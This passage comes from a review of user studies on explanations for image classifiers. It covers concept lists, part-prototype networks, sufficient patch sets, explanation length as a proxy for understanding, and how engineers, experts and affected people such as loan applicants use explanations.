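| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts. They base that limit on how well participants recognized concepts and how many they preferred, not on prediction accuracy, which was about the same with 8 concepts as with 32. Given a choice of five lengths, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Participants' predictions were at most five percentage points more accurate with concepts than with example images, a small difference given that the standard deviations across participants were 22 to 30 points.

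The recognition figures affect how reliably people can apply a formal explanation. Suppose a proof shows that three concepts guarantee a label, and all three are in a new photograph. A reader who spots each with a probability of 72%, independently of the others, will find all three only 37% of the time. These misses are in addition to the detector's.

Newer methods can make concepts easier to identify. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, asked 58 people to match a concept highlighted in an image to one of five candidates, each illustrated with examples. They succeeded 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with a method called MCD. Yet people called 62% of MCD's concepts recognisable and 50% of ACE's, although this difference was not statistically significant. Feeling that you recognise a concept is evidently different from being able to find it in a new image. The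 study compared only concept methods and did not ask anyone to predict the network's labels.

### Prototypes and sufficient patches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked online workers to judge prototypes from several prototype networks. The workers accepted 95% of TesNet's prototypes and 66% of ProtoPNet's as making sense on their own. But when they saw a prototype beside the part of a new image that the network had matched to it, they judged the two similar only 43% of the time for TesNet, 40% for ProtoPNet, and even less often for the other networks.

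From the ten most activated prototypes, the workers could nevertheless guess the network's decision 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and between 85% and 93% of the time for three other networks. However, each prototype came with its strength and class number, so the workers could answer by picking the class with the most support. Davoodi and colleagues had also removed every image that the network would have classified differently using only those ten prototypes. The high scores therefore show only that people can add up the evidence, not that they know what it means. For ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes, the workers guessed correctly 49% of the time.

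*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing sufficient explanations on people. Its method, SAG, finds minimal sets of grid squares that pass a masking test but are not proven sufficient. SAG shows people a graph of up to three such sets and how far the network's confidence falls as squares are removed. Sixty students saw pairs of partly covered photographs and chose the one they thought the network would label with more confidence. They took longer with the graph but answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for two kinds of heatmap, both close to the 5 expected from guessing.

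The questions suited the graph because it directly shows the effect of covering squares, which a heatmap shows only indirectly. In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw the sufficient sets without the rest of the graph scored significantly lower, so part of the benefit came from seeing what happens when a set loses one of its squares. Formal methods could provide similar information without extra computation by showing the counterexamples that the deletion procedure already finds.

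Bassan and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in favour of sufficient explanations. In it, Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed Anchors, found that people predicted a model's decisions more accurately after seeing several such explanations than after seeing additive importance scores. Anchors does not prove that its explanations are sufficient, so the benefit may come from their form rather than from any guarantee.

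None of these studies compares proven explanations in pixels with proven explanations in larger units. *FaCT* (2025) shows 38 people the same learned concepts with and without the pixels behind them, but it measures how interpretable they find the concepts, not how well they can predict the network. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learn to predict a simulated classifier whose true reasons the researchers know, and each of four groups sees heatmaps with a different degree of correctness. A direct test could adapt this design by keeping correctness at 100% and giving each group a different unit.

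### Length as a stand-in for understanding

Papers on formal explanations usually report an explanation's length instead of testing readers. Ramaswamy and colleagues' times and recognition rates show that length captures some of the reader's effort, but the arrangement of the units also matters. Colin and colleagues measured how well each heatmap compresses as an image file. By this measure, a solid patch is simpler than the same number of scattered pixels. The simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

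The main weakness of length as a measure is that a method can shorten an explanation by making its units more complex. In the extreme case, a concept detector that reports "ship-like" exactly when the network would classify an image as "ship" gives a proven explanation with a single unit, from which the reader learns nothing. Something similar happens in real networks. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one per class, that reached about 88% accuracy, but the prototypes looked very little like the image regions they matched. ProtoPool's formal explanations for birds are much shorter than ProtoPNet's, but people found ProtoPool's decisions far harder to guess.

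A list of concepts can also be short because the vocabulary is poor. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one network's label "hockey arena" using two sets of labelled photographs. One set gave "grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard", and the other gave "plaything, road". The second list is half as long and much less informative.

Ten vague concepts can be less informative than 40 exact facts. If a reader judges each concept correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten judgements will be right only 35% of the time. The reader can check all 40 facts if they are recorded values, such as a person's age or income. But exact facts do not help a reader predict new cases if they fit only one case, as a list of 200 pixel values usually does. For prediction, a reader needs statements that cover many cases and needs to be able to tell which cases those are. The length of an explanation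 does not measure how well it meets either requirement.

Shortening an explanation can also remove the fact a reader wanted. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software agents with explicit goals and beliefs, not neural networks. Participants received either every reason for an action, only the reasons for choosing it over a particular alternative, or no explanation. Among the 104 people analysed, the shorter answers led to higher trust. When people compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the shorter answer in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and neither clearly in the remaining two. In one scenario, a robot explained why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The short answer left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may be why people preferred the full one. However, in two scenarios, people who received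 full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none.

### Engineers, experts and people affected by a decision

Most participants in these studies were online workers or students, so the results may not apply to engineers. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants rated their experience of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average, and the researchers suggest that developers might accept longer explanations in return for accuracy. Colin and colleagues caution that the most useful explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) found such a difference among seven people who rated explanations made of feature scores. Lay readers' ratings rose most when the researchers added text written for the context, while experts preferred brief explanations. This is weak evidence, because the study was so small and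 measured only ratings.

An engineer debugging a network can use explanations that are too long to read, because a program can search them. Small units help to locate a fault, as in the case of the printed codes, which superpixels merged with the surrounding paper. The engineer may also want many explanations of one decision, since a fault could appear in only some.

Someone refused a loan has different questions, such as whether the facts were right and what would have to change. The applicant can check a unit like "Recorded income: 21,000" against a payslip. "Low financial stability" is shorter, but the applicant cannot dispute it without knowing which facts produced it. A contrastive explanation is more useful than a sufficient one for working out what to change, provided it includes only things the applicant can alter. Winikoff recommends letting people name the alternative they have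 in mind, which here might be a smaller loan.

Explanations based on concepts suit readers who can check for those concepts themselves. If a doctor reads that a network found bone spurs in an X-ray, she can look for them and may catch a false detection, but a patient has to take the explanation on trust.
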